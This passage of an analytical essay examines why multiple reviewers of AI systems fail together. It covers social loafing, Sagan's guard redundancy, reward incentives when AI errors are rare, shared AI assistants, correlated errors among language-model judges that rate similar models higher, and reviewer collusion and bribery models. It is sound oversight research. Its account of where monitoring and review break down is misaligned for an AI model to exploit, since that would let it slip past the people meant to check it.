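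We can calculate the product rule's prediction from these averages by treating an unchecked diagnosis as a miss.

| | Share of diagnoses left unchecked |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 22% |
| One person with a partner | 41% |
| Both partners, predicted from the rate of people alone | 4.9% |
| Both partners, predicted from their own rate | 17% |
| Both partners, observed | 13% |

The pairs left almost three times as many diagnoses unchecked as the product of the solo rates predicts. The whole difference arose because each person checked less when working in a pair. Partners skipped slightly fewer of the same trials than they would have if each had skipped independently at their paired rate. An organisation could therefore find no correlation between its reviewers and still get a badly wrong answer from pᵏ because it had measured p on people working alone.

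The experiment is limited as evidence about missed errors because the controller never failed, so the researchers measured effort and not detection. With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference between pairs and individuals does not show that a partner adds nothing. The pairs did leave fewer diagnoses unchecked than people working alone.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two further experiments with a similar task in which the automation did fail. Participants who worked with a partner and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even together the partners did no better than one person. But when participants expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. This suggests that the participants could have kept up their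 effort but needed a reason to do so.

A loss of 25% matters most for careful reviewers. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 90% of bad cases and misses 10%. With a partner, they catch a quarter fewer, or 67.5%, and miss 32.5%. Two such reviewers with independent errors both miss 10.6% of bad cases, slightly more than one of them would miss alone. With the same loss, a pair does worse than a single reviewer whenever each would miss less than one ninth of bad cases alone. If each would miss 1% alone, the pair would miss 6.6%. The experiments did not test such careful people, who may well lose less than a quarter of their catches, so these figures illustrate how large the effect could be and are not a forecast.

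The partner can also be a machine. Gizmodo reported on a later experiment, also by Cymek's group at the Technical University of Berlin, in which people inspecting circuit boards spotted fewer defects if they believed that a competent robot had already inspected the boards. Someone who approves an AI system's work after an automated safety check is in a similar position. Cymek, quoted on Robohub, calls the laboratory setting the study's main limitation, since the participants knew that researchers were watching. The study's senior author, Linda Onnasch, expects a greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring.

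### Sagan's guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar reasoning to nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons.

The first is that an extra component can bring down the whole system. A second engine helps an aircraft if the first one stops, but it can also catch fire. Likewise, an extra guard may be the one who helps the terrorists. The second is *social shirking*, Sagan's term for people slacking off because they expect others to do the job. The third is *overcompensation*, in which people who feel safer take more risks, which may offset the extra protection.

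All three have counterparts in AI review. If a panel must be unanimous, one corrupt reviewer cannot force an approval, but each new reviewer of an unreleased model also gets access to it. If one reviewer in 100 would steal or sabotage the model, the chance that a panel of five includes at least one such person is almost 5%. A company with three reviewers may also overcompensate by letting an AI agent attempt actions that the company would never have allowed with one.

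*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004), an essay on Sagan's article, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that the error survived partly because there were so many reviewers. That is possible, but a hundred people might also miss the same fault because they all rely on the same drawing, and we cannot tell from the crash alone which happened.

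Sagan illustrated shirking with a simple model. A guard working alone stops an attack with probability 0.75, and every additional guard lowers each guard's probability by 0.15. That probability is 0.60 with two guards, 0.45 with three, and zero with six.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depends on how one models the loss of effectiveness as guards are added. Bunn found it more plausible that each new guard multiplies colleagues' effectiveness by a fixed factor, such as 0.85 or 0.95. In all these models, guards fail independently once their effectiveness is set, so the chance that every guard fails is easy to calculate.

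| Guards | No shirking (product rule) | Multiply by 0.95 | Multiply by 0.85 | Subtract 0.15 (Sagan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 8.3% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.4% | 9.6% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 8.5% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 44.4% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 8.8% | 100% |

In Sagan's version, two guards are best, and five are worse than one. With a factor of 0.85, five are best, and with 0.95, extra guards keep helping well beyond six. But even at 0.95, the product rule underestimates the chance that all five guards fail by a factor of about nine.

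The monitoring experiments give some idea of the first step in this table. Participants with one partner verified 25% fewer diagnoses in the first study and found 25% fewer failures in the later ones, a factor of 0.75, which is worse than either of Bunn's. A pair of guards would then fail 19% of the time, still less than one guard's 25%. The experiments did not test groups of three or more, so they do not show whether a third person would reduce effort by as much again, the point on which Sagan's curve differs from Bunn's.

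Bunn also added to both sides of the argument. A facility that enlarges its guard force in a hurry may rely on overtime, which tires the guards, or on shorter training and weaker background checks. The overtime problem applies directly to AI review, where requiring a second approval without hiring anyone gives each reviewer twice as many cases and half the time for each. On the other hand, guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stay and fight. It would also have enough people to apply a two-person rule to critical tasks, and one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five.

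The analogy between guards and reviewers is imperfect. Guards need numbers to win a fight, and the risk analyst George Apostolakis doubted that adding guards is redundancy, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. A reviewer who can reject a case can stop it alone, so redundancy describes a review panel better than a guard force. Bunn's argument about courage applies to reviewers only if they need allies before they dare to reject something.

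*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) later simulated Sagan's three mechanisms together. In the model, managers notice a gap in security and hire guards to close it. The capacity to supervise the guards stays the same, so infiltration becomes easier as the force grows. Infiltration then lowers security, and managers respond by hiring more guards. According to a conference version of the paper, only the budget stops this cycle.

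The simulation supported two of the mechanisms. Infiltration made the extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made the system inefficient and infiltration more damaging. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it left the system vulnerable to harm from infiltration. These results follow from the model's assumptions and don't show how real guards behave. One assumption is that infiltration gets easier when supervision doesn't keep pace with the number of guards. If managers in the model also hired supervisors, adding guards might never backfire.

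Bunn had proposed getting real data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a plant. But guards know when these exercises are happening, and people are least likely to shirk when they know someone is testing them. Sagan recalled at a 2017 panel that the exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats (transcript from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, 2017).

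### Rare errors and the price of attention

Another explanation for loafing, cited by Cymek and colleagues, is that people put effort into a shared task only to the extent that they expect it to affect a result they value. A reviewer of a very reliable AI system may expect their effort to have very little effect even when working alone, because there are rarely any errors to find.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of Wharton call the consequence the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to the school's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed to keep people attentive rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A firm may then reasonably accept occasional failures without any review, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its reviewers attentive.

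Suppose that reading an output carefully takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer and always reveals any error, while a quick glance never does. The employer cannot see how carefully anyone reads, so it pays a reward R for each output that turns out to be correct. If a share a of the AI's outputs contain errors, careful reading raises the reviewer's expected pay by a × R, so it is worth the effort only if R is at least 1/a dollars. That is $10 when one output in ten is wrong, $100 when one in 100 is wrong and $1,000 when one in 1,000 is. The employer also has to pay this reward for every output that was correct to begin with.

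Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version for effort that can vary continuously. Let q(e) be the probability that a reviewer who makes effort e catches an error, and c(e) the cost of that effort. With a reward R per correct output, the reviewer works up to the point where a little more effort brings in as much as it costs:

R × a × q′(e) = c′(e)

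where q′ and c′ are the rates at which q and c rise with effort. To keep e the same while a falls, R must rise in proportion to 1/a. The theorem covers every payment that depends linearly on accuracy, including pay based on random spot checks, if reviewers value money in proportion to its amount.

More elaborate payment rules may be cheaper, but Yin and colleagues prove that the cost still grows without limit as errors become rarer, for any payment that depends only on observed accuracy and never falls when accuracy improves. Their minimum cost for such rules grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/a. When errors fall from one in ten to one in 1,000, it triples, whereas the minimum for linear rules rises a hundredfold. The general result also covers payment for agreeing with other reviewers. Agreement is a poor test of attention here because two people who both accept whatever the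 AI produces will always agree.

Adding a second reviewer further weakens the incentive to read carefully. Suppose that one output in 100 is wrong, the first reviewer catches 90% of the errors, and both reviewers receive the reward when the panel's final answer is correct. The second reviewer's careful reading then changes the result only once in 1,000 outputs, so the reward needed to make it worthwhile rises from $100 to $1,000. The better the first reviewer is, the less reason the second has to pay attention. The first reviewer also has less reason to pay attention if they expect a diligent colleague to catch what they miss. People who respond only to such rewards therefore have a reason to loaf even if they are not lazy and have not misunderstood anything.

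As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of the outputs and paying a bonus for each one that a reviewer corrects. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the bonus is $20, careful reading earns an expected $1 per output, however rarely the AI itself errs. The bonus also depends on the reviewer's own corrections, so having a good colleague does not reduce it. The scheme works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from the AI's own. Otherwise, they can collect the bonus and skim everything else.

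These results assume that reviewers know how reliable the AI is and care only about money and effort. Professional pride, fear of blame or concern for a patient could keep someone attentive at no extra cost. Some evidence suggests that effort does depend on how reliable the AI appears. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The testers in Anthropic's study also rejected fewer dangerous commands the longer they had been approving requests, although tiredness could also explain this. Working less on cases where the AI is confident can be sensible for a single reviewer with limited time, but panel members who all do this are likely to be least attentive on the same cases, so several of them may miss the same confident mistake.

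## Reviewers who use the same AI assistant

A person who approves an AI agent's work may face thousands of lines of logs and be tempted to start with an AI-written summary, risk score or list of possible faults. If every reviewer on a panel reads the same summary and it leaves out the one dangerous command, they can all miss it. In that case the assistant is a common cause of their errors, like the approval screen that cuts off long commands. Blinded review doesn't remove this cause, because everyone still reads the same summary.

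The damage can be hard to see, because the assistant may make each reviewer better. Suppose that reviewers miss 10% of bad cases on their own (p = 0.1) and the AI misses only 5% (a = 0.05). Each reviewer adopts the AI's verdict with probability π = 0.5 and otherwise judges alone. Each then misses 7.5% of bad cases, a clear improvement. But for a panel of k reviewers,

P(joint failure) = a × (π + (1 − π)p)ᵏ + (1 − a) × ((1 − π)p)ᵏ

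With the assistant, three reviewers all miss a case with probability 0.0084. Without it, three independent reviewers would all miss a case with probability 0.001. The assistant cuts each reviewer's miss rate by a quarter, from 0.1 to 0.075, but makes joint failure about eight times as likely. An organisation that tested its reviewers one at a time and cubed the new miss rate would estimate the probability of joint failure at 0.0004.

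### A radiologist who reads after an AI

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, compared how radiologists read mammograms after an AI had read them and after a colleague had. The images came from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system did the first readings and drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read all 220 cases, and could keep, delete or add boxes. The boxes came from the AI in a random half of the cases and from a radiologist in the rest. The second reader learned the source of the boxes in a separate random half. The second reader's decision was final.

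The researchers had set the AI's threshold so that it would find about as many cancers as the first radiologists did. Even so, the final decisions caught 85.2% of cancers when the AI read first and 90.7% when a radiologist did.

The counts suggest that radiologists trusted the AI too little. Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and all 13 marks came from the AI. The gap between 85.2% and 90.7% amounts to only about ten cancers, so these dismissals more than account for it. If the AI's mark alone had been enough to refer a woman for tests, the 13 would not have been missed, although many more healthy women would have had tests too. An AI that can block a case by itself on a review panel is therefore quite different from one whose objection a person may overrule.

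Second readers still missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed, but only 13 of the 316 that the first reader had found. The error correlation is about 0.61 for AI and human first readers combined. Roughly 14 of the 32 shared misses followed an AI reading and 18 followed a radiologist's, so there is no sign that second readers were more likely to repeat the AI's misses than a radiologist's.

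The sample contained far more cancer than a screening programme would. Only about six in 1,000 women have cancer at an ordinary screening, and readers who find it in more than a third of cases are likely to be more alert. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for real screening. The comparison between the two orders is more reliable, because the cases shown with the AI's boxes were chosen at random. But it involves one hospital and one AI system at one threshold, and one author works for the system's manufacturer. The study also did not test whether two people who see the same AI boxes miss the same cancers.

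### Checking an answer one has already seen

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on whether people can tell when an AI's answer is wrong. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who chatted with it freely were right 69% of the time, so human involvement made the answers worse. A second group also read an AI-written argument for each side and was right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model's score alone.

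In the main experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the translation of Lojban, an invented language. For each question they gave a first estimate, saw an answer from the stronger model GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half the freelancers also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

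GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. The freelancers' final accuracy was 74% without the suggestions and 73% with them, about what they would have scored by copying GPT-4 every time. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as confirmation.

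All the freelancers saw the same twelve wrong answers, so the members of a panel drawn from them would probably have made many of the same mistakes. Recchia and colleagues do not report how often two people erred on the same question. In their statistical model, belief in the correct answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people, which may mean that people tended to err on the same questions. But the model includes the estimates people made before they saw GPT-4's answer, so some of the variation must come from the questions themselves.

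The paper also reanalyses an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, shorter conversations were associated with more correct answers. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered what they knew and deferred to the chatbot on everything else. This strategy is sensible for one person but bad for a panel, because the reviewers then depend most on the AI in the cases that none of them understands.

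These were laypeople, and both models are now old. Experts may catch more errors, but a more accurate AI also gives them more reason to defer to it. A reviewer who admits doubt can pass the case to someone else, but deference may discourage people from admitting it. In an experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, the share of people willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% when AI advice was available.

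### Does shared advice make errors more alike?

Few experiments directly measure whether reviewers who use the same AI assistant make the same errors. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that AI advice makes different people's choices converge, but this harms a review panel only when they converge on a wrong choice. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies and found that AI makes people's creative work slightly more similar. Creative tasks have no correct answer, so this finding is weak evidence about shared errors.

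*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors of 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital. The trainees learned to judge whether nodules in lung scans were cancerous, and then each diagnosed the same 30 scans. Some saw an AI's assessment during training, some while diagnosing, some both times and some never. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans. The researchers formed every possible panel of three within each group and compared the panels' majority votes with what independent errors would have produced.

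| AI assistance | One trainee correct | Majority of three correct | Majority if errors were independent | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |

The trainees' errors were less correlated when they had the AI's help only during diagnosis. When an unaided trainee misjudged a scan, about 57% of the others in the group misjudged it too, compared with their overall error rate of 32%. With the AI's help, these figures were about 31% and 25%, so the error correlation fell from roughly 0.36 to 0.09.

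The shared AI seems to have had the opposite effect from a common cause of error, plausibly because it removed errors that the trainees already shared. The unaided trainees had all attended the same one-hour lecture and misread the same scans, many of which the AI got right. Not every trainee adopted the AI's own five errors, because those who had the AI only during diagnosis rejected its wrong verdicts about two-thirds of the time. A shared assistant does the most harm to a panel whose members would otherwise have erred independently and who rarely question its advice.

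The result is less reassuring for missed cancers. Trainees who had AI only during diagnosis raised fewer false alarms but missed 29% of the cancers, compared with 21% for those who never had AI. He and colleagues measured dependence for all errors combined, so we can't tell how much the misses alone overlapped. A panel that passes a scan only when everyone calls it harmless could have missed more cancers with the AI, even though its members' errors were less alike overall.

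Shared training may also matter. The trainees who saw the AI's assessments only during training had the largest shortfall. In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, the shortfall was also slightly larger after AI-assisted training (5.8 points) than without AI (5.2 points). But the average number of people who shared an error fell in both experiments, so the evidence that AI training leads people to make the same errors is weak. All the participants were novices, and the researchers formed the panels only in their calculations.

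*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for AI influence outside the laboratory, on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the crowd's forecasts moved towards AI forecasts. The effect was no longer significant once Spiro allowed for everyone's movement towards the true outcome. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also much more accurate than the AI models it tested, so the forecasters had little reason to copy the models.

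### When one adviser helps a panel

The opinion-leader model from jury theory can represent a shared assistant, with the AI as the leader. *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts* (Karge, Ferguson et al., 2026) uses this model to work out how often a group is sure to be right. It assumes that people form their own opinions before they see the AI's answer, independently of each other and of the AI, and that the answer with the most votes wins.

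In one example, 50 people choose among three answers, and on average each is 30 percentage points more likely to pick the right one than either wrong one. The theorem guarantees that, without AI, the group is right at least 78.9% of the time. If the AI is right 80% of the time and people copy it 5% of the time, the guarantee rises to 82.7%.

A poor adviser has the opposite effect. *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, by Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, considers the same group copying an AI that is right only 20% of the time. With 10% copying, the guarantee drops to 15.9%. But that paper uses a cruder formula, in which more copying lowers the guarantee even if the AI is always right. The newer formula gives about 47% for the same case, still far below 78.9%, if the AI's errors are split evenly between the two wrong answers.

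These guarantees are lower limits, and they can be very loose. If the 50 people's wrong votes are split evenly, the group would actually be right about 99% of the time without any AI. A higher guarantee is therefore not proof that the AI makes the group right more often. The limit on the copying probability π, which matches the earlier one when there are only two answers, is more informative:

π < d / (1 + d)

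Here d is people's advantage for the right answer over a wrong one. In the example d is 0.3, so the limit is about 23%.

An AI assistant must be more accurate to help a panel in which every reviewer must approve than to help a single reviewer. The reviewers from the start of this section miss 10% of bad cases on their own and copy the AI half the time. The AI helps one such reviewer if it misses fewer than 10% of bad cases, but it must miss fewer than 2.5% to help a panel of two, about 0.5% for three, and about 0.02% for five. Independent reviewers rarely all miss the same bad case, so the assistant can easily add more joint failures than it prevents.

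The requirement is lower if the reviewers already fail together. In the common-shock example, a faulty screen made three reviewers with p = 0.1 fail jointly with probability 0.0107. If each reviewer copies, half the time, an AI that reads the full log and misses 5% of bad cases independently of the screen, that probability falls slightly, to 0.0098. When the reviewers were independent, the same AI raised it from 0.001 to 0.0084. An organisation therefore has to know how correlated its reviewers' errors already are before it can tell whether an assistant will make joint failure less likely.

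### AI reviewers in place of people

An organisation could also replace some of its reviewers with AI systems from different companies and give each its own vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent such votes are. Nine language models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each pair was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

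Each of the nine models was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the items, and the average error correlation between two models was 0.39. The effective number of judges was 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items. Multiplying their error rates predicts 0.04 such items, about 1,300 times too few. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

The majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best model clearly beat the majority, although nobody could have identified that model without knowing the answers. Choosing models from different developers did not help much, since each of the three most strongly correlated pairs consisted of models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

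Some of these "errors" are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. But where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Spiro reports a correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, but part of that arises because the measure subtracts the same outcome from every forecast, so two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have a correlation of 1.

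The overlap may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models on multiple-choice tests. It measured how often two models gave the same answer, including the same wrong one, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Among pairs of similarly accurate models from different developers, the more accurate pairs were more alike. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the tests were all multiple-choice, so the trend may differ for current models or for tasks such as reviewing an agent's actions.

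Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, one model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate. An AI reviewer may therefore be weakest at checking a system that makes the same mistakes it does, and adding more reviewers of the same kind won't correct this.

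None of these correlations can be used to estimate the correlation between people. Kohli estimates an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for ten human annotators, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli draws labels at random from the pooled answers, so the estimate can't show whether two particular colleagues think alike. People who share a profession may also be much more correlated than these annotators. The correlation was about 0.54 for the Dutch radiologists who read without seeing each other's verdicts, which is higher than for the nine AI judges.

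The model studies are also relevant to human panels whose reviewers use assistants from different companies. The assistants' errors are still likely to coincide, so the reviewers gain less independence than the different brands suggest. For the same reason, a second or third AI reviewer is likely to add less than the first.

The first AI reviewer may still be worth adding if it is good at the cases people find hard. In a small example from Sossavi and colleagues, seven cancers appeared as faint asymmetries. Four of these were each missed by at least one of the five first radiologists, while the AI missed none. This is only weak evidence that people and the AI miss different cases, because five people have more chances to miss something than one AI does. To benefit from such a difference, people have to judge the case before they see the AI's verdict. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026)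 propose a procedure like this, which collects human and AI judgments separately instead of having a person accept or reject the AI's advice.

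## Why collusion is a joint decision, and what experiments on it found

Reviewers who collude pass a case they know is bad, whereas those who copy a colleague, leave the checking to someone else or trust the same AI summary do so by mistake. Each reviewer has to decide whether to go along with the others, so the chance of collusion depends on what they expect of each other as well as on how honest each would be alone.

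### A chain of decisions

Suppose that each of three reviewers, deciding alone, would knowingly pass a bad case 10% of the time if there were something to gain. Multiplying these rates gives 0.1³ = 0.001, which is right if each turns corrupt separately. For collusion, someone has to propose it, the others have to accept, and nobody may report it. By the chain rule,

P(collusion) = P(someone proposes it) × P(the second accepts, given the proposal) × P(the third accepts, given that the second has accepted) × P(nobody reports it, given that all have agreed)

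This formula does not include the individual rate of 10%. A proposal can also be tacit. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe leaders who deliberately ignore their subordinates' dishonesty as a primary case of "collaborative corruption". A senior reviewer who lets a case through with a meaningful look may not need to say anything.

Here are two invented panels, on the assumption that nobody reports an agreement once everyone has joined it.

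| Panel | Someone proposes | Second accepts | Third accepts | Probability of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 5% | 50% | 50% | 0.0125 |
| Strangers | 5% | 10% | 10% | 0.0005 |

The friends collude 12.5 times as often as the product, 0.001, implies, and the strangers collude half as often as it implies. The product is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of collusion.

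Even the Boole–Fréchet upper limit, which caps joint failure at the lowest individual miss rate, can be too low if those rates come from testing reviewers alone. If one reviewer proposed collusion 30% of the time and each of two colleagues accepted 80% of the time, the panel would collude 19% of the time, almost twice the 10% rate at which each member would misbehave alone. The limit still holds for the rates at which reviewers pass bad cases while on the panel, but those may be much higher than the rates an organisation would find by tempting its reviewers one at a time.

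The table probably understates how much riskier a panel of friends is than a panel of strangers, because it assumes that a proposal is equally likely in both. People who expect a refusal have good reason not to ask. Suppose that a friend who refuses reports the proposal one time in ten, while a stranger who refuses reports it half the time. The proposer asks one colleague and approaches the other only if the first agrees. Among friends, both agree 25% of the time and someone reports the proposer 7.5% of the time, so proposing is worthwhile if the gain from success is more than about a third of the loss from a report. Among strangers, both agree 1% of the time and someone reports the proposer 49.5% of the time, so the gain would have to be more than about fifty times the loss.

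Someone can also report the collusion after everyone has agreed to it. If each of the three friends independently has a 20% chance of doing so, the agreement survives with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, and the probability of successful collusion falls from 0.0125 to 0.0064. There is some evidence that the prospect of exposure deters people. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, ran a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries and found substantially less bribery when a monitor was present. They attribute the drop to people's belief that the monitor would expose them.

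Collusion adds to the risk of honest error in the same way as a shock in the common-shock model. If three honest reviewers all miss a bad case with probability 0.001, the panel of friends fails with probability 0.0125 + 0.9875 × 0.001, or about 0.0135. Collusion accounts for more than nine-tenths of this, so better training or a clearer screen would hardly reduce it.

### The economics of bribing a supervisor

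Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published as an article the following year, Tirole (1985) considers an organisation with three levels: a principal, a supervisor and an agent who does the work. In AI review, the principal would be the company, the supervisor a reviewer, and the agent perhaps a development team that wants its model released.

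Tirole's example is a production engineer who samples a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. If the principal could observe every payment, a fixed wage would be enough to keep the engineer honest, because the engineer would gain nothing by lying. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, the two are better off agreeing on a false report and sharing what it earns them. In the extreme case, where the principal has no other information about quality, the engineer is useless and the principal would do better not to hire one.

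The hidden reward is usually not money, because a bribe leaves evidence. Tirole mentions defence contractors who later give jobs to the officials they dealt with, and workers who make a foreman's life easier by causing no trouble. Affection and respect can also be rewards. No court will enforce these bargains, so they depend on trust, which grows when the same people deal with each other repeatedly. Tirole uses this to explain why organisations move supervisors around and hire outside consultants. He also sees an advantage in anonymous refereeing at academic journals, where author and referee deal with each other only once.

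Tirole's model has one supervisor. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, added a second who is equally willing to take bribes, and showed that the two can be made to police each other. Suppose a development team would gain $10,000 from a false report. With one reviewer, the company would have to match the largest possible bribe by offering $10,000 for the truth, which would use up everything it saved. With two, the team has to bribe both, so each gets at most $5,000 if it splits the money equally. The company promises that if the two reports disagree, it will pay the truthful reviewer $6,000 and impose a penalty worth $6,000 on the other.

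A reviewer who expects the other to lie can take the $5,000 bribe or earn $6,000 by exposing the lie. A reviewer who expects the other to tell the truth would lose $1,000 by lying, after the penalty. Telling the truth is better in both situations, so both do, and the company never has to pay the reward. By the same arithmetic, five reviewers could get at most $2,000 each, and a reward slightly above that would break up their agreement.

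This is the best theoretical argument for larger panels, but it depends on conditions that review of AI systems often won't meet. The supervisors in the model always learn the truth and can prove it, but real reviewers make honest mistakes. If two honest reviewers each miss 10% of bad cases independently, they will disagree on 18% of the bad cases, and each time the company would punish someone who was only careless or unlucky. It could require proof of intent, but then a reviewer who took a bribe could claim to have overlooked the problem.

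The two supervisors must also be unable to talk to each other, and Kofman and Lawarrée note that collusion becomes more likely if they meet repeatedly. A reviewer who expects ten more bribes of $5,000 would give up $50,000 to collect one reward of $6,000. Separating reviewers is easiest for an organisation with a very large pool of them.

A second reviewer is expensive, so a company might prefer to send one only occasionally and threaten a harsher penalty. Under what Kofman and Lawarrée consider reasonable limits on rewards and penalties, this fails if the company always tells reviewers whether they are first or second, and also if it never does. It works if the company sometimes tells the second reviewer, without letting the team know when. A second reviewer who knows that the first has filed a false report can claim the reward for certain, and so would demand a larger bribe than the team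 can afford after bribing the first.

Larger rewards and penalties have side effects too. According to *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993), raising the punishment for a manager who fails an audit also raises the bribe the manager will offer the auditor. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) shows that rewards meant to stop supervisors taking bribes can tempt them into extortion. For example, a reviewer who earns a bonus for reporting bad outputs could threaten a team with a false report on a good one. In the paper's model, the fear of extortion can make it best to tolerate some bribery.

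### What an extra reviewer changes

Adding a reviewer makes collusion harder because a bribe of fixed size must be split among more people, and one more person may refuse or report it. Suppose the new member of the panel of friends has a 50% chance of agreeing to collude and, if they agree, a 20% chance of later reporting the agreement. The probability of collusion then falls by 60%, whereas the product rule would predict a fall of 90%.

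Much of this protection disappears when the gain does not have to be shared. If everyone on the panel receives the same bonus when a product launches on time, the tenth reviewer gains as much from a bad approval as the first. A new member may also be more willing to collude because the others have agreed. If a fourth member accepts 90% of the time because three respected colleagues already have, and never reports anyone, adding that member lowers the probability of collusion by only 10%. Each new member also slightly raises the chance that someone proposes collusion, since anyone on the panel can suggest it.

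A company that enlarges its panels without hiring anyone can increase repeated contact between reviewers. If it picks each panel at random from a team of six, any two colleagues share on average one case in 15 with panels of two, one in five with panels of three, and two in five with panels of four. Each case has more reviewers, but the same people also have far more opportunities to learn whom they can trust with a dishonest suggestion.

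### Two officials with a veto each

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend requiring two people to approve a decision, a rule German speakers call the "four-eyes principle". *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this rule on 192 participants at the University of Munich. Some played clients who could offer a bribe, and the rest played officials who could accept it. The instructions used neutral language and never mentioned corruption.

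In each round, the client could transfer up to 12 units of money, worth five euro cents each, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The official could reject the transfer, keeping a third of the tripled sum while the rest went to the public, or accept it and keep everything. An official who accepted then chose whether to favour the client in return, which cost the official 4 units, earned the client 16 and cost the public 24. The "public" was either four other participants or a donation to the charity Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

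A purely selfish official would never return the favour in the last round, because it only costs money. The same reasoning then rules it out in each earlier round, so a selfish client would never pay. People don't behave like this. In an earlier bribery game, Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999) found that mutual favours can sustain bribery and that harm to outsiders made no apparent difference. Bribery fell significantly when corrupt pairs ran a small risk of losing all their earnings.

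In the two-official versions of Schikora's game, both officials had to agree to every corrupt step. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat by text for one minute, and if they did not reach agreement, the less corrupt option applied. Each official therefore had a veto, like a reviewer on a panel that must be unanimous.

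Schikora uses the product rule to predict how often two officials would complete a deal if they decided independently. Single officials completed 25% of the possible deals, so two should have completed roughly 6%. The exact prediction is somewhat higher, because larger bribes made everyone more willing, but it cannot exceed 25%. Two officials actually completed 47% of deals when each received the full bribe and 42% when they had to split it. Both figures are significantly higher than for one official.

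Splitting the bribe reduced corruption, as the theory predicts, but only by five percentage points, and the difference was weakly significant. Clients also offered more when the bribe was split, an average of 4.15 units compared with 3.58 when each official received the full amount.

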